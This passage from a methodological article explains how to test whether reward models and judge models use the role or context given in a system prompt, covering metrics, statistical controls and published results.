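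When the role is missing, Pitis and colleagues' formula for an ideal scorer averages the margins over the possible contexts. If the two contexts in the item are equally likely and there are no others, that average is $g$. A tester can score the request with no role stated and compare the resulting margin with $g$. For the leaf item, a margin near −0.8 would suggest that the reward model defaults to the child context, and one near −2.1 that it defaults to the specialist context, although the missing text could affect the scores in other ways too.

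Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a related split in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, dividing the gap between two responses' scores into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. They want to stop training from widening the gap without regard to the prompt. In a swap test, the user's request stays the same, so $g$ includes any effect of the request that both contexts share. A reward model may therefore have a large $g$ for a good reason, such as one answer covering the question better.

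Margin change is also useful when a change of role makes more people prefer a response, but still not a majority. In one version of the chemistry item, 45% of reviewers prefer the hint when it comes from a tutor and 10% prefer it when it comes from a reference service. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each share $p$ into a margin by taking the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives −0.2 for the tutor and −2.2 for the reference service. The human margin change is therefore 2.0, which the tester can compare with the reward model's margin change. This method needs dozens of votes per context, because three unanimous votes would give infinite log-odds.

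### Flip rate, accuracy and chance

Ignoring ties, a reward model can do one of three things on an item that should reverse. It can choose the right response under both contexts, choose the wrong response under both, or choose the same response twice and get one context right. Let the shares of items with these outcomes be $b$, $w$ and $s$, which add up to 1. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = b + w, \qquad \text{per-context accuracy} = b + \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{paired accuracy} = b$$

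The table gives the results for a reward model that ignores the role and for a scorer that tosses a fair coin under each context.

| Measure | Ignores the role | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin change | 0 | 0 on average |
| Flip rate | 0% | 50% |
| Per-context accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Paired accuracy | 0% | 25% |

Published work usually reports per-context accuracy, which is easy to misread. A reward model that ignores the role scores 50%, so 75% is only halfway between ignoring the role and a perfect result. Models that behave differently can also have the same accuracy. A model that gets both contexts right on 60 of 100 items and chooses the same response twice on the other 40 has a per-context accuracy of 80%. So does a model that gets both right on 70 items, both wrong on 10 and chooses the same response twice on 20, but it changes its choice between contexts on 80 items instead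 of 60.

If only the per-context accuracy $a$ is available, the paired accuracy could be anywhere from $2a - 1$ to $a$. For example, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labels in 74.8% of cases when Pitis and colleagues gave it the scenarios in their RPR dataset, so its paired accuracy could be anywhere from 49.6% to 74.8%. These limits are approximate because some contexts in the evaluation probably lacked their partners. With the context hidden, a scorer that gives each response a fixed score should get exactly 50% on complete pairs, but the reported figures range from 49.4% to 52.3% across models.

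Another weakness of flip rate is that it includes flips in the wrong direction. If a reward model reacts to the contexts in a way unrelated to their meaning, about half of its flips will be wrong. With a flip rate of 30%, a split of 27 correct flips to 3 wrong ones is good evidence that the reward model uses the context, while 16 to 14 is almost none. A tester should therefore report $b$ and $w$ separately.

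Published flip rates can also have different denominators. *Using Context Is Not Enough* counts flips only among predictions that were correct before the change, so its average of about 14% for swapped user histories is a share of those predictions, not of all items. On items where the preference should reverse, this kind of flip rate equals the paired accuracy divided by the accuracy under the first context. For example, a reward model that is right on 80% of these items before the swap and flips on half of those has a paired accuracy of 40%.

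The arithmetic changes again when there are more than two responses. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models choose the right reply when a user's stored preference fits one situation but not another. These models choose replies and are not reward models. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee, but in one of the two situations has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. The user's request and the four candidate replies are the same in both situations. One reply follows the preference, two depart from it, and one is off the subject.

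Lu and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the model chooses correctly in both situations, as in paired accuracy. A model that picks at random would succeed on 12.5% of pairs, because one reply in four is right when the preference fits and two in four are right when it doesn't. They also report selectivity, which is how often the model follows the preference when it fits minus how often the model does so when it doesn't fit. A model that always or never follows the preference has a selectivity of 0. With only two replies, selectivity would equal $b - w$, or twice the per-context accuracy minus 1.

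On invariance items, A should win under both contexts, so the reward model passes when both margins are positive, which means $g > |e|$. A large general preference for A is desirable here. Testers should report accuracy on these items separately from accuracy on items where the preference should reverse, because a combined figure would hide a reward model that ignores the role.

### Ties and answer order in judge models

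Trained reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but judge models that rate on a short scale often do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two commercial judge models rate each response ten times with a single digit, then averaged the ratings. The averages were still tied for 27% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt with one judge and 36% with the other.

How a tester handles ties can change the result a good deal. If a judge gives every response a 3 and the tester breaks ties by tossing a coin, the judge gets a paired accuracy of about 25%, although its scores carry no information. A better rule is to count a tie as half right in the per-context accuracy and as a failure in the paired accuracy. The judge then gets 50% and 0%, the same as a reward model that ignores the role. The tester should also report the share of ties, since a tie under one context and a clear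 preference under the other may still mean that the role affected the judge's scores.

If the judge's internal probabilities are available, the tester can avoid most ties by multiplying each possible rating by the probability the judge gives it and adding up the results, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did for open judge models. For example, if the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, that response scores 3.4. If the probabilities for the other response are 80% and 20%, it scores 3.2, although the most likely rating for both is 3.

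Response order is a further problem with pairwise judges, which read two responses together and may favour whichever comes first. If the tester keeps the same order under both contexts, a judge that always chooses the first response will choose the same response twice and correctly fail the test. But if the order changes along with the context, the judge's choice flips on every item, and on about half of them it chooses the right response under both contexts without using the role.

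The tester can prevent this by running both orders under both contexts, which takes four calls per item. A context counts as right only if the judge chooses the expected response in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the tester records a tie. A judge that always picks the first response then gets a paired accuracy of 0%. The stricter rule also lowers the chance level to about 6%, because a judge that guesses on every call would pass one item in 16, so these results are not comparable with results from a single order.

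### Comparing margins between reward models

Flips and accuracy depend only on which response scores higher, so testers can compare them between reward models. Margin changes are harder to compare because they also depend on the scale of the scores. If one reward model's scores are all twice as large as another's, the two rank responses the same way, but the first model's margin changes are twice as large. In principle, the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the scale, because a margin of 1 should mean that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response. But reward models can be overconfident or underconfident, and those trained on ratings use the units of the rating scale.

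One solution is to divide by a typical spread. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski express the drop in a response's score under an unrelated prompt in standard deviations of the model's original scores. For margin changes, the spread of raw scores is a poor choice because it includes the offsets. In the six main reward models they studied, an estimated 34% to 64% of the variation in scores on one dataset lay between prompts. Dividing by this spread would make the role effect look small in a reward model with large offsets. A better divisor is the standard deviation of the reward model's margins on a common set of ordinary response pairs. If that standard deviation is 2.6 for the reward model in the leaf example, its margin change of 1.3 becomes 0.5.

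Squeezing each score into the range from 0 to 1 is a bigger problem. The function $\sigma$ in the Bradley-Terry formula does this. It keeps the scores in order but compresses high scores more than middling ones. Applied to the four scores in the leaf example, it gives a margin change of 0.23. If the tester first adds 1.5 to the biologists' scores, the result falls to 0.01, and adding 2.5 makes it negative. The result now depends on the offset, which cancels out when the margins are computed from raw scores. Testers should therefore subtract the raw scores before they apply any transformation that isn't a straight line.

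### Confidence intervals

The four scores for an item share a request and two responses, so they are not independent, and treating them as independent gives the wrong uncertainty. For example, a reward model that ignores the role gets exactly one of the two contexts right on every item, so its per-context accuracy is 50% for any selection of items. With 200 items, treating the 400 judgments as separate coin tosses would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, although this accuracy has no sampling error.

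The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole items. The tester draws 200 items at random from the 200 available, allowing repeats and keeping each item's four scores together, and recalculates the measure. The tester repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a paired accuracy of 60% on 200 items, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

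Items may also share material. If 200 items use only ten pairs of roles, a reward model that handles one pair wrongly may fail all 20 items built on it. The tester should then resample whole pairs of roles, keeping each pair's items together. Lu and colleagues similarly resample the 45 stored preferences covered by their 1,227 pairs, with 1,000 repetitions. If all the items for each pair of roles pass or fail together, the test of 200 items has only ten independent results, and its margin of error is about 30 percentage points instead of 7. Ten groups are also too few for a reliable bootstrap. For a test of social roles, writing items for new pairs of roles may therefore be more useful than adding requests for the old ones.

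To compare two reward models, the tester should draw the same items for both each time and calculate the difference in their pass rates. Suppose one model passes 120 of 200 items, and the other passes the same 120 and ten more. Their separate intervals overlap, at about 53% to 67% and 58% to 72%. But the interval for the 5-point difference runs only from about 2 to 8 points, because the models' results differ on just ten items and the second model passes all ten.

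## Controls that separate use of the role from reaction to wording

A narrow confidence interval shows that a context swap changed a reward model's preferences, but not why. Replacing "tutor" with "reference service" changes the prompt's wording as well as the role, and a reward model may react to the wording without using what it implies about the assistant's job. A result of no change can also have other explanations, such as a software setting that deletes the system prompt. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs controls, which are extra comparisons that would produce different scores if the model uses the role than if another explanation is correct.

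### What any change of prompt does to the scores

Scores might move with any change to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this by keeping each response fixed and replacing the whole prompt, rather than a role. They used seven reward models and 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses. The table gives the average fall in a response's score, in standard deviations of the model's original scores, and the share of responses that scored highest under their own prompt. Each range covers the seven models.

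| Replacement prompts | Average fall in score | Own prompt scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 1.09 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| Four random prompts of similar length | 1.06 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| Four nearest prompts by wording | 1.19 to 3.38 | 90% to 98% |
| Four nearest prompts by meaning | 1.16 to 3.31 | 88% to 98% |
| Three related prompts that ask for something else | 1.08 to 2.55 | 94% to 97% |
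| Three paraphrases of the original | 0.12 to 0.23, up or down | – |

For one of the Skywork reward models, replacing the prompt with a random one lowered the score by 3.16 standard deviations on average, while paraphrasing the prompt changed it by only 0.18. These models clearly distinguish a reply that answers the question from one that doesn't, and rewording the question has little effect on their scores. A judge model rated 90% of the paraphrases as preserving the task.

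These figures compare one response's scores under two prompts, so they include the prompt offsets. The random prompts come from the same collection as the originals, so the offsets should roughly cancel in the average. A language model wrote the related prompts and the paraphrases, so their offsets could differ systematically from the originals'.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether scores react to the prompt alone by using a fixed reply that suits any prompt equally, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." When the original prompt was compared with four random prompts, the reply scored highest under the original in 19% to 21% of cases, about the 20% expected by chance. When it was compared with three related prompts, five models stayed near the chance level of 25%, but the other two reached 43% and 47%. For those two, part of the fall in scores under related prompts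 is a reaction to the prompt alone. A tester reporting score shifts can apply the same control by scoring a neutral reply under both roles.

The researchers also replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." This experiment comes closer to measuring margins, because it shows how the differences between responses to one request change. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four rated responses per prompt, they compared six of the models' scores with human ratings. With the original prompt, a response that people rated one standard deviation higher than another response to the same prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With the fixed instruction, this fell to between −0.19 and 0.21. The models' preferences among fixed responses therefore depend heavily on the request.

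A role swap leaves the request in place, so it may affect scores much less than replacing the whole prompt would. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the effect of replacing a prompt shrank as the replacement came closer to the original. When the replacement was a question from a different domain, 97% to 99% of responses scored higher under their own prompt, compared with 69% to 79% when it was a sub-question of the original. Scores fell by only 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations with the sub-question.

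Small additions can also change preferences. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models on pairs of chat responses in which one was known to be better. They made ten kinds of change to the prompts or responses, none involving roles, and tested whether each one lowered a model's confidence in the better response. Adding a random, meaningless username after the user's instruction significantly lowered the confidence of 12 models, and adding a meaningless web link did so for 13. Extra spaces around punctuation did so for only three. If a change had no effect, about one of the 26 models would still show a significant drop by chance at the 5% level.

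The margin could therefore move after a role swap only because the wording changed, as it can with a stray username. To check this, the tester can write two versions of each context with the same meaning. Suppose the margin in the chemistry item is 0.9 and 0.6 under two wordings of the tutor context, and −0.1 and −0.4 under two wordings of the reference-service context. Rewording moves the margin by 0.3, while changing the role moves it by 1.0 on average. If both figures were about 0.3, the swap would give no evidence that the model uses the role.

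### Role words and what they stand for

A reward model might pass an item by matching words in the reply to words in the context. The chemistry replies contain no role words, which removes the most obvious overlap. To test for word matching directly, the tester creates a decoy by adding "As your tutor" to the start of the worked answer, which is the wrong reply for a tutor, and scores it again under both contexts. The phrase should not make the worked answer the better reply for a tutor, so if the model's preference under the tutor context switches to that answer, the model is probably matching words.

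The nearest prompts in the table provide some evidence against simple matching. Prompts that shared many words with the original lowered scores almost as much as random prompts did for six of the seven reward models, and slightly more for the seventh. But the nearest of 519 prompts may not be very similar to the original, and the two contexts in a swap test usually share far more words.

A reward model could also react to a label without using the facts behind it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, separated the two for cultures. They took 100 items about everyday cultural knowledge for each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and edited the responses in four ways:

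- They changed the core cultural content and kept the explicit cultural label.
- They removed the label and kept the content.
- They changed the language of the response.
- They rephrased the sentences.

The first edit should change the score a lot because it makes the response wrong for the culture. Zhang and colleagues regard the other three as superficial. They tested five trained reward models that output a number and five generative ones. The top trained model and the top two generative models on the researchers' own cultural benchmark reacted strongly to changed content and only weakly to the other edits. The other seven did the reverse, so their scores depended more on labels, language and phrasing than on whether the cultural content was right.

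The prompt stayed the same while the response changed, so the prompt offset cancels for the trained models, as it does in a preference margin. For the generative models, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the response given the prompt. Translating the response can change that probability a lot even if the model would rate both versions equally when prompted to judge them.

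The language of a reply may also be more than a superficial feature, since someone who asks in Arabic may have good reason to prefer an answer in Arabic. Removing labels and rephrasing are therefore fairer comparisons with changing the content than switching languages is.

A tester can make similar edits to the contexts of a role swap. To remove the label, the tester describes the job without naming it: "You help pupils work through exercises set by their chemistry teacher." To keep the label and change the content, the tester writes "You are Tutor, the reference service for a school chemistry course." The reward model should score the hint higher under the description and the worked answer higher under the misleading name. A model that reacts only to the word "tutor" will wrongly prefer the hint under the misleading name, and it has nothing to react to in the description. Human reviewers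 should check the misleading version too, because some may take the name to mean that the service is supposed to teach.

### Length and tone of the role text

The two contexts in an item can differ in length or tone as well as in role. Role descriptions written for real products often differ in these ways. For example, one might be a paragraph about a caring tutor and the other a single curt line about a lookup service.

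In the substitution experiment, matching the length of the random prompts changed the results very little, so prompt length explains almost none of the large penalty for a wrong prompt. The effect of a role is smaller, however, and a small effect of length could still matter in comparison.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, varied the length of personas given to models that write answers, not to reward models. A persona is a prompt that casts the model as, for example, a mathematician or a safety monitor. On JailbreakBench, a test of harmful requests, a long safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, while the shortest version raised it by about half as much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with a long one. The long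 personas also contained more detail about the role, so these results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

A crossed design can separate the effect of the role from the effect of context length. The tester writes a short and a long version of each context, keeping the added sentences as similar as possible, and scores both responses under all four contexts. The table shows invented margins for the chemistry item, with the hint as response A.

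| Context | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reference service | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Changing the role moves the margin by 1.2 whether the context is short or long, and lengthening the context moves it by 0.4 for either role. A tester who compared the short tutor text with the long reference-service text would report a margin change of 1.6 and overstate the role's effect by a third. The same design works for tone, with a warm and a neutral version of each context.

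Hu and colleagues also compared expert personas with random ones, which helps control for the presence of any role description. For an instruction-tuned model, the expert persona that matched the task generally did better than a random one. For two models trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and STEM, whether or not it matched the subject. The researchers conclude that these gains came mainly from the added text. In a swap test, the tester can add an unrelated role, such as a museum guide, to see whether it raises the hint's score as much as the tutor role does.

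### Stereotyped reactions

A reward model can correctly identify who the reader is and still use that information badly. For example, a user asks why a circuit breaker keeps tripping, and one reply suggests measurements with a clamp meter while the other explains what a breaker is and advises calling an electrician. The model's preference should change if the context describes an electrician instead of a homeowner, but not if it describes a female electrician instead of a male one. A model that shifts towards the simpler reply for the woman is using the text of the context, but in a way that reviewers would reject.

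These items keep the relevant fact constant and vary a detail that should not matter. They complement the invariance items that use a false technical answer. The tester should check the margin as well as which response is preferred, because a bias of half a point may not change any preferences in the test but may still affect the choice between other replies with closer scores.

Some details are harder to classify. Knowing that a user is 78 may help predict what size of text they can read comfortably, but it is weak evidence of whether they can follow instructions for a router. As with other disputed items, the tester can state the relevant fact in both contexts. If both contexts include the user's years of experience managing computer networks, age gives little reason to prefer the simpler instructions.

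### Testing many swaps at once

These controls multiply the number of comparisons. If a tester runs ten independent comparisons at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Zang and colleagues designed their method for this problem, and it can be applied to role swaps with small changes.

They begin with the confidence that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the better response, $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the preference margin. For each item $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. With $N$ items, an average fall of $\bar{\Delta}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the method calculates

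$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{effect size} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s}$$

To find out how large $t$ could be by chance, the software flips the sign of each $\Delta_i$ at random and recalculates $t$. If the change has no systematic effect, a rise in confidence should be as likely as a fall of the same size, so the flipped data are as plausible as the real data. After $B$ rounds, of which $c$ gave a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is

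$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

With 999 rounds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For a role swap, the tester can use each item's margin change in place of $\Delta_i$. If several items share a pair of roles, the software should flip their signs together, for the same reason that a bootstrap should resample whole pairs.

Zang and colleagues then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/L$, and accepts the first $k$ results. Suppose ten role swaps give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, with the other five above 0.2. Five results are below 0.05, but the procedure accepts only the first three, because 0.012 is below its limit of 0.015 while 0.03 and 0.04 exceed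 their limits of 0.020 and 0.025.

The version in *Reward Auditor* allows for groups in which real effects are more common. Each test gets a weight $w_i$, the estimated probability that it has no real effect, and its limit becomes

$$\frac{0.05\,k}{L\,w_i}$$

If the weight were 0.5 for all ten swaps, the limits would double and all five results would pass. Weighting could help if, for example, a reward model responds to most changes of audience but few changes of relationship. But with only ten swaps, the weights would be little better than guesses, so the ordinary procedure is safer.

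A large enough sample makes even a trivial effect statistically significant, so Zang and colleagues count a model as vulnerable only if the effect is significant and the effect size exceeds a margin set by the tester. For a role swap, a sensible margin is the typical effect of a paraphrase.

### When the scores or preferences don't change

If a swap has no effect, the tester should first check that the role reached the reward model. Chat templates are the rules that join the parts of a conversation into one string, and some have no place for a system prompt. Depending on the template, the software may report an error, discard the system prompt or merge it into the user's first message. If it is merged, the reward model still receives the role, but the test no longer shows how the model treats a system prompt.

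The surest control is to print the exact string the model receives and check that it contains the role. Identical scores for every response under both roles also suggest that the role is missing from the input, because a reward model almost always gives slightly different scores to different strings.

Other template errors are harder to spot, such as omitting the marker that normally closes the input. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it, one Skywork model's average penalty for a random prompt fell from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51, and another model's fell from 3.25 to 0.28. These models had probably learned to produce their score at that marker. Removing the opening marker made almost no difference. A tester who builds the string by hand and forgets the closing marker could wrongly conclude that a reward model barely reacts to its prompt.

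Truncation can also cause a false null. Software that cuts long inputs from the left starts by removing the system prompt, which contains the role. Cutting from the right keeps the role but removes the ends of long responses, which may include the part that suits one role better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut from the right at 4,096 tokens and confirmed that their longest HelpSteer2 input had 3,746.

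Some studies are designed so that the scorer never receives the role. Hu and colleagues gave personas to the models that wrote the answers and measured quality with MT-Bench, whose standard judge prompt has no slot for a role. With that prompt, the scores can only show whether the persona led to an answer that the judge rates highly in general. In one of their examples, a writing persona raised the score of a draft email from 7 to 9 out of 10. The persona may have improved the email, but the result doesn't show whether the judge would prefer a different email for a different role.

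Once the role is in the reward model's input, an explicit instruction makes a good positive control. The tester puts "Always answer in French" in one system prompt and "Always answer in English" in the other, then scores a French and an English reply under each prompt to a request that doesn't specify a language. A reward model that fails this item has a general problem with system prompts, which is enough to explain its failures on role items. If it passes, it can use the system prompt but may still not work out what a role requires.

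Some evidence suggests that reward models react to text before the latest message. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything except the user's last message from 163 longer conversations, the final response's score moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 scorers, some of them judge models. This is well above the effect of a paraphrase. However, earlier messages often contain facts that the reply depends on, while a role only affects which reply is more suitable.

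The items may instead be at fault. If both replies suit both audiences equally well, an unchanged preference is the correct result. Reviewers' votes under each context are the main control, and a null result matters only on items where those votes clearly change. Running a second scorer is an easy further check. If a strong judge model passes the same items, they contain enough information for a scorer to use the role.

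A strong general preference can also hide a real role effect, as it did in the leaf item. To reduce its influence, the tester can have several writers produce replies for each role, score them all with no role stated, and pair replies whose scores are close. Even a modest role effect can then change which reply scores higher. Results on these pairs belong in a separate group, since the tester chose them to be easy to reverse.

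A result that isn't significant may be imprecise. Suppose reviewers' votes imply a margin change of 2.0, and the reward model's scores are on the same scale. A confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.5 rules out an effect close to that size. An interval from −1.0 to 2.4 includes both no effect and the 2.0 change implied by the votes, so the tester needs more items.

### Result patterns and their readings

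The table assumes that reviewers have confirmed the expected direction of every item.

| Result | Readings it allows |
|---|---|
| Each response has exactly the same score under both roles | The role did not reach the scorer |
| Both scores shift equally and the margin stays the same | The role text affects only the prompt offset |
| The margin changes no more than it does after a paraphrase | Reaction to wording, or a role effect too small to detect |
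| The margin changes as much after an unrelated role is added | Reaction to the presence of any role text |
| The margin follows the role word even when the job behind it changes | Reaction to a label or to shared words |
| The margin changes as expected, but the preference does not reverse | Use of the role, with a stronger general preference |
| The preference reverses as expected, but invariance items also change | A crude rule or stereotype attached to the role |
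| The preference reverses as expected, and every control holds | Use of the role, at least for roles like those tested |

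## Results when the role, situation or culture is stated outright

Pitis and colleagues seem to have run the first large test that keeps the responses fixed and changes the context. They used their RPR datasets and Multifaceted Bench, so their swaps change a criterion, a situation or a multi-part system prompt rather than a single social role. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old.

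The table covers the eight existing models. UltraRM and Mistral RM are trained reward models that don't treat context specially. Prometheus-2 is a judge model fine-tuned to apply written criteria. The other five are judge models without that fine-tuning. "Instruct" marks the versions trained to follow instructions. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the model chose the labelled response when its input included the context.

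| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 79.9 | 67.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 67.9 | 63.4 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 72.6 | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

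With the context hidden, the scores were near 50%, as intended, except for Prometheus-2's 57.3% on Multifaceted Bench. Every model in the table, including the two trained reward models, therefore uses the context to some extent. UltraRM's 87.6% on criteria implies a paired accuracy of at least about 75%, so the model changed its preference correctly on most pairs. For scenarios, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 55%.

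Training to follow instructions made more difference than size. The 8B Instruct version of Llama 3 beat the 70B base version on all three datasets, by 5 to 12 points.

### Why accuracy falls when the context describes a situation

All eight models scored lower on scenarios than on criteria. UltraRM dropped 10.3 points and GPT-4 Turbo dropped 15.3. As a share of each model's score above 50%, the drops were between a quarter and two fifths. The scenario and criteria versions of RPR use the same requests and responses, so differences in how well the responses are written can't explain the drops.

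The obvious explanation is that a scenario requires the model to take an extra step and infer what someone needs from their circumstances. Inferring what a tutor should do from the word "tutor" is the same kind of step.

Noisier labels could also lower the scores. Some of the scenarios may imply the wrong criterion, or none, and the human reviewers rejected 5% of their labels, compared with 3% for criteria. To see how much this matters, let $t$ be a model's true accuracy and $q$ the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

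$$a = t(1-q) + (1-t)q$$

With 3% of the criteria labels wrong, UltraRM's score of 87.6% on criteria implies a true accuracy of 90%. At the same true accuracy on scenarios, with 5% of those labels wrong, it would score 86.0%, but it scored 77.3%. Label errors of this size therefore explain less than 2 of the 10 lost points. Even a 9% error rate, near the top of the reviewers' confidence interval, would lower the score only to about 83%. About 16% of the scenario labels would have to be wrong to explain UltraRM's whole drop, and about 21% to explain GPT-4 Turbo's.

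Another reason to doubt that noise is the main cause is that a version of Mistral RM that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned on similar items reached 96.2% on the scenarios. No model could do that if 16% of the labels were wrong at random. The fine-tuned model might have learned some of GPT-4 Turbo's systematic mistakes, since GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the training labels. But the human reviewers, who had no such training, agreed with almost as many of the labels. Most of the drop probably comes from a real weakness in working out what a situation calls for.

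Length could also contribute, since the scenarios are much longer than the criteria and include more background. Nobody seems to have tested short scenarios against long criteria, a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

RPR scenarios may also be easier for reward models than a bare role. In the pineapple item, the second scenario mentions a business competition but also nearly states the criterion, saying that the student wants to "highlight the economic benefits" of the topping. "You are the tutor for a school chemistry course" gives no comparable hint about whether to withhold the answer. If accuracy falls by 10 points or more when a scenario replaces a criterion, it could fall again when a job title replaces the scenario, although Pitis and colleagues did not test this.

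### Results with system prompts

Multifaceted Bench produced the lowest scores. The best existing model, Llama 3 Instruct with 70 billion parameters, reached 68.7%. UltraRM reached 65.5% and GPT-4 Turbo reached 64.0%, a difference too small to mean much with 918 comparisons.

There is more reason to doubt the labels here, because at least 200 of the reference answers do not follow the system prompt they were written for. If UltraRM could only guess on 200 of the 918 comparisons and got half of them right, it would need to be right on about 70% of the rest to reach its overall score of 65.5%. Bad labels of this kind would therefore explain only 4 or 5 points of its shortfall. The fine-tuned model's score of 78.7% also suggests that the labels contain more usable information than UltraRM's score reflects.

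The responses are probably a larger part of the problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the two responses in each RPR pair to contrast with each other. It wrote the Multifaceted answers without that aim, so two of them may differ little on the points that matter. If one system prompt asks for a patient explanation and another for practical examples, a patient explanation with practical examples suits both. So the lower scores on Multifaceted Bench do not show that models use system prompts less well than scenarios. A fair comparison would keep the RPR responses and rewrite the scenarios as system prompts.

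Pitis and colleagues also added contexts to three ordinary preference datasets. Each pair of responses has one context and one correct choice, so these experiments do not test a context swap. HHH contains 222 human preferences, most of them categorized under helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. The researchers wrote one context per category, much as a deployer writes one system prompt for many conversations. With these contexts, UltraRM's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.1%, about six more correct choices, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 87.1% to 87.3%. On the original RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons, similar contexts raised UltraRM's accuracy from 71.5% to 73.7% but lowered Prometheus-2's from 77.8% to 75.5%.

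Such small gains are hard to interpret. The models may have ignored the context, or they may have already assumed the right one, as most people do when a question is about safety. GPT-4 wrote a plausible context for each request in 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Adding these contexts raised UltraRM's agreement with the users from 77.1% to 78.7%. Agreement reached 85.8% when GPT-4 saw which answer the user had chosen before writing the context. That context contains information about the correct choice, so the result is a poor guide to real use, but it does show that UltraRM's preferences on ordinary data respond to context when the context is informative enough.

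### Contexts that ask for nonsense or bad answers

Pitis and colleagues then tested contexts that should be obvious to any model. The nonsense criterion describes a game in which responses should make no sense and ratings should be random, so a model that follows it should agree with the dataset's labels about half the time. Under the negative criterion, which begins "We are seeking bad examples", poor responses should get higher ratings. Lower agreement is better here because the model should reverse its usual preferences.

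The table shows agreement with the original labels, in per cent. "Plain" means that the model saw no criterion.

| Model | Arena: plain | Arena: nonsense | Arena: negative | Preference Bench: plain | Preference Bench: nonsense | Preference Bench: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 88.8 | 59.7 | 46.7 |
| Mistral RM | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 89.4 | 80.8 | 50.5 |
| Prometheus-2 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 95.0 | 87.6 | 71.1 |
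| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 62.4 | 57.5 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 72.7 | 54.3 | 69.8 | 88.3 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 60.6 | 28.9 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 67.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 49.3 | 30.9 |

UltraRM's agreement with Chatbot Arena users fell only from 77.1% to 71.9% when the context asked for bad answers. Reversing every preference would have lowered it to 22.9%, so the actual fall is consistent with UltraRM reversing about one choice in ten. The same calculation gives about three in four for GPT-4 Turbo. The 8B Instruct version of Llama 3 reached 85.0% on RPR criteria, but its agreement barely changed on either dataset.

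UltraRM's RPR results show that it can use context, even though it fails the negative criterion, which is a sort of positive control. A likely reason for the difference is that both responses in an RPR item are good, so UltraRM has little general preference between them and a modest context effect is enough to determine which one it scores higher. Chatbot Arena comparisons are often between a good answer and a worse one, so the context has to overcome a strong preference.

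That explanation is incomplete. UltraRM starts with even higher agreement on Preference Bench, yet the negative criterion lowered its agreement there to 46.7%. The reason for the difference between the two datasets is unclear, so it would be unwise to quote the 71.9% as a general measure of how little UltraRM responds to negative criteria.

The nonsense results are weaker evidence. A trained reward model gives the same input the same score every time, so it cannot rate at random. The instruction also combines two conflicting requirements, that the response be nonsensical and that the rating be random. A model that follows the first should prefer the less sensible of two responses, which would put its agreement below 50%. The larger Llama 3 Instruct model's 28.9% agreement on Preference Bench could therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the instruction, although Pitis and colleagues treat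 50% as the ideal.

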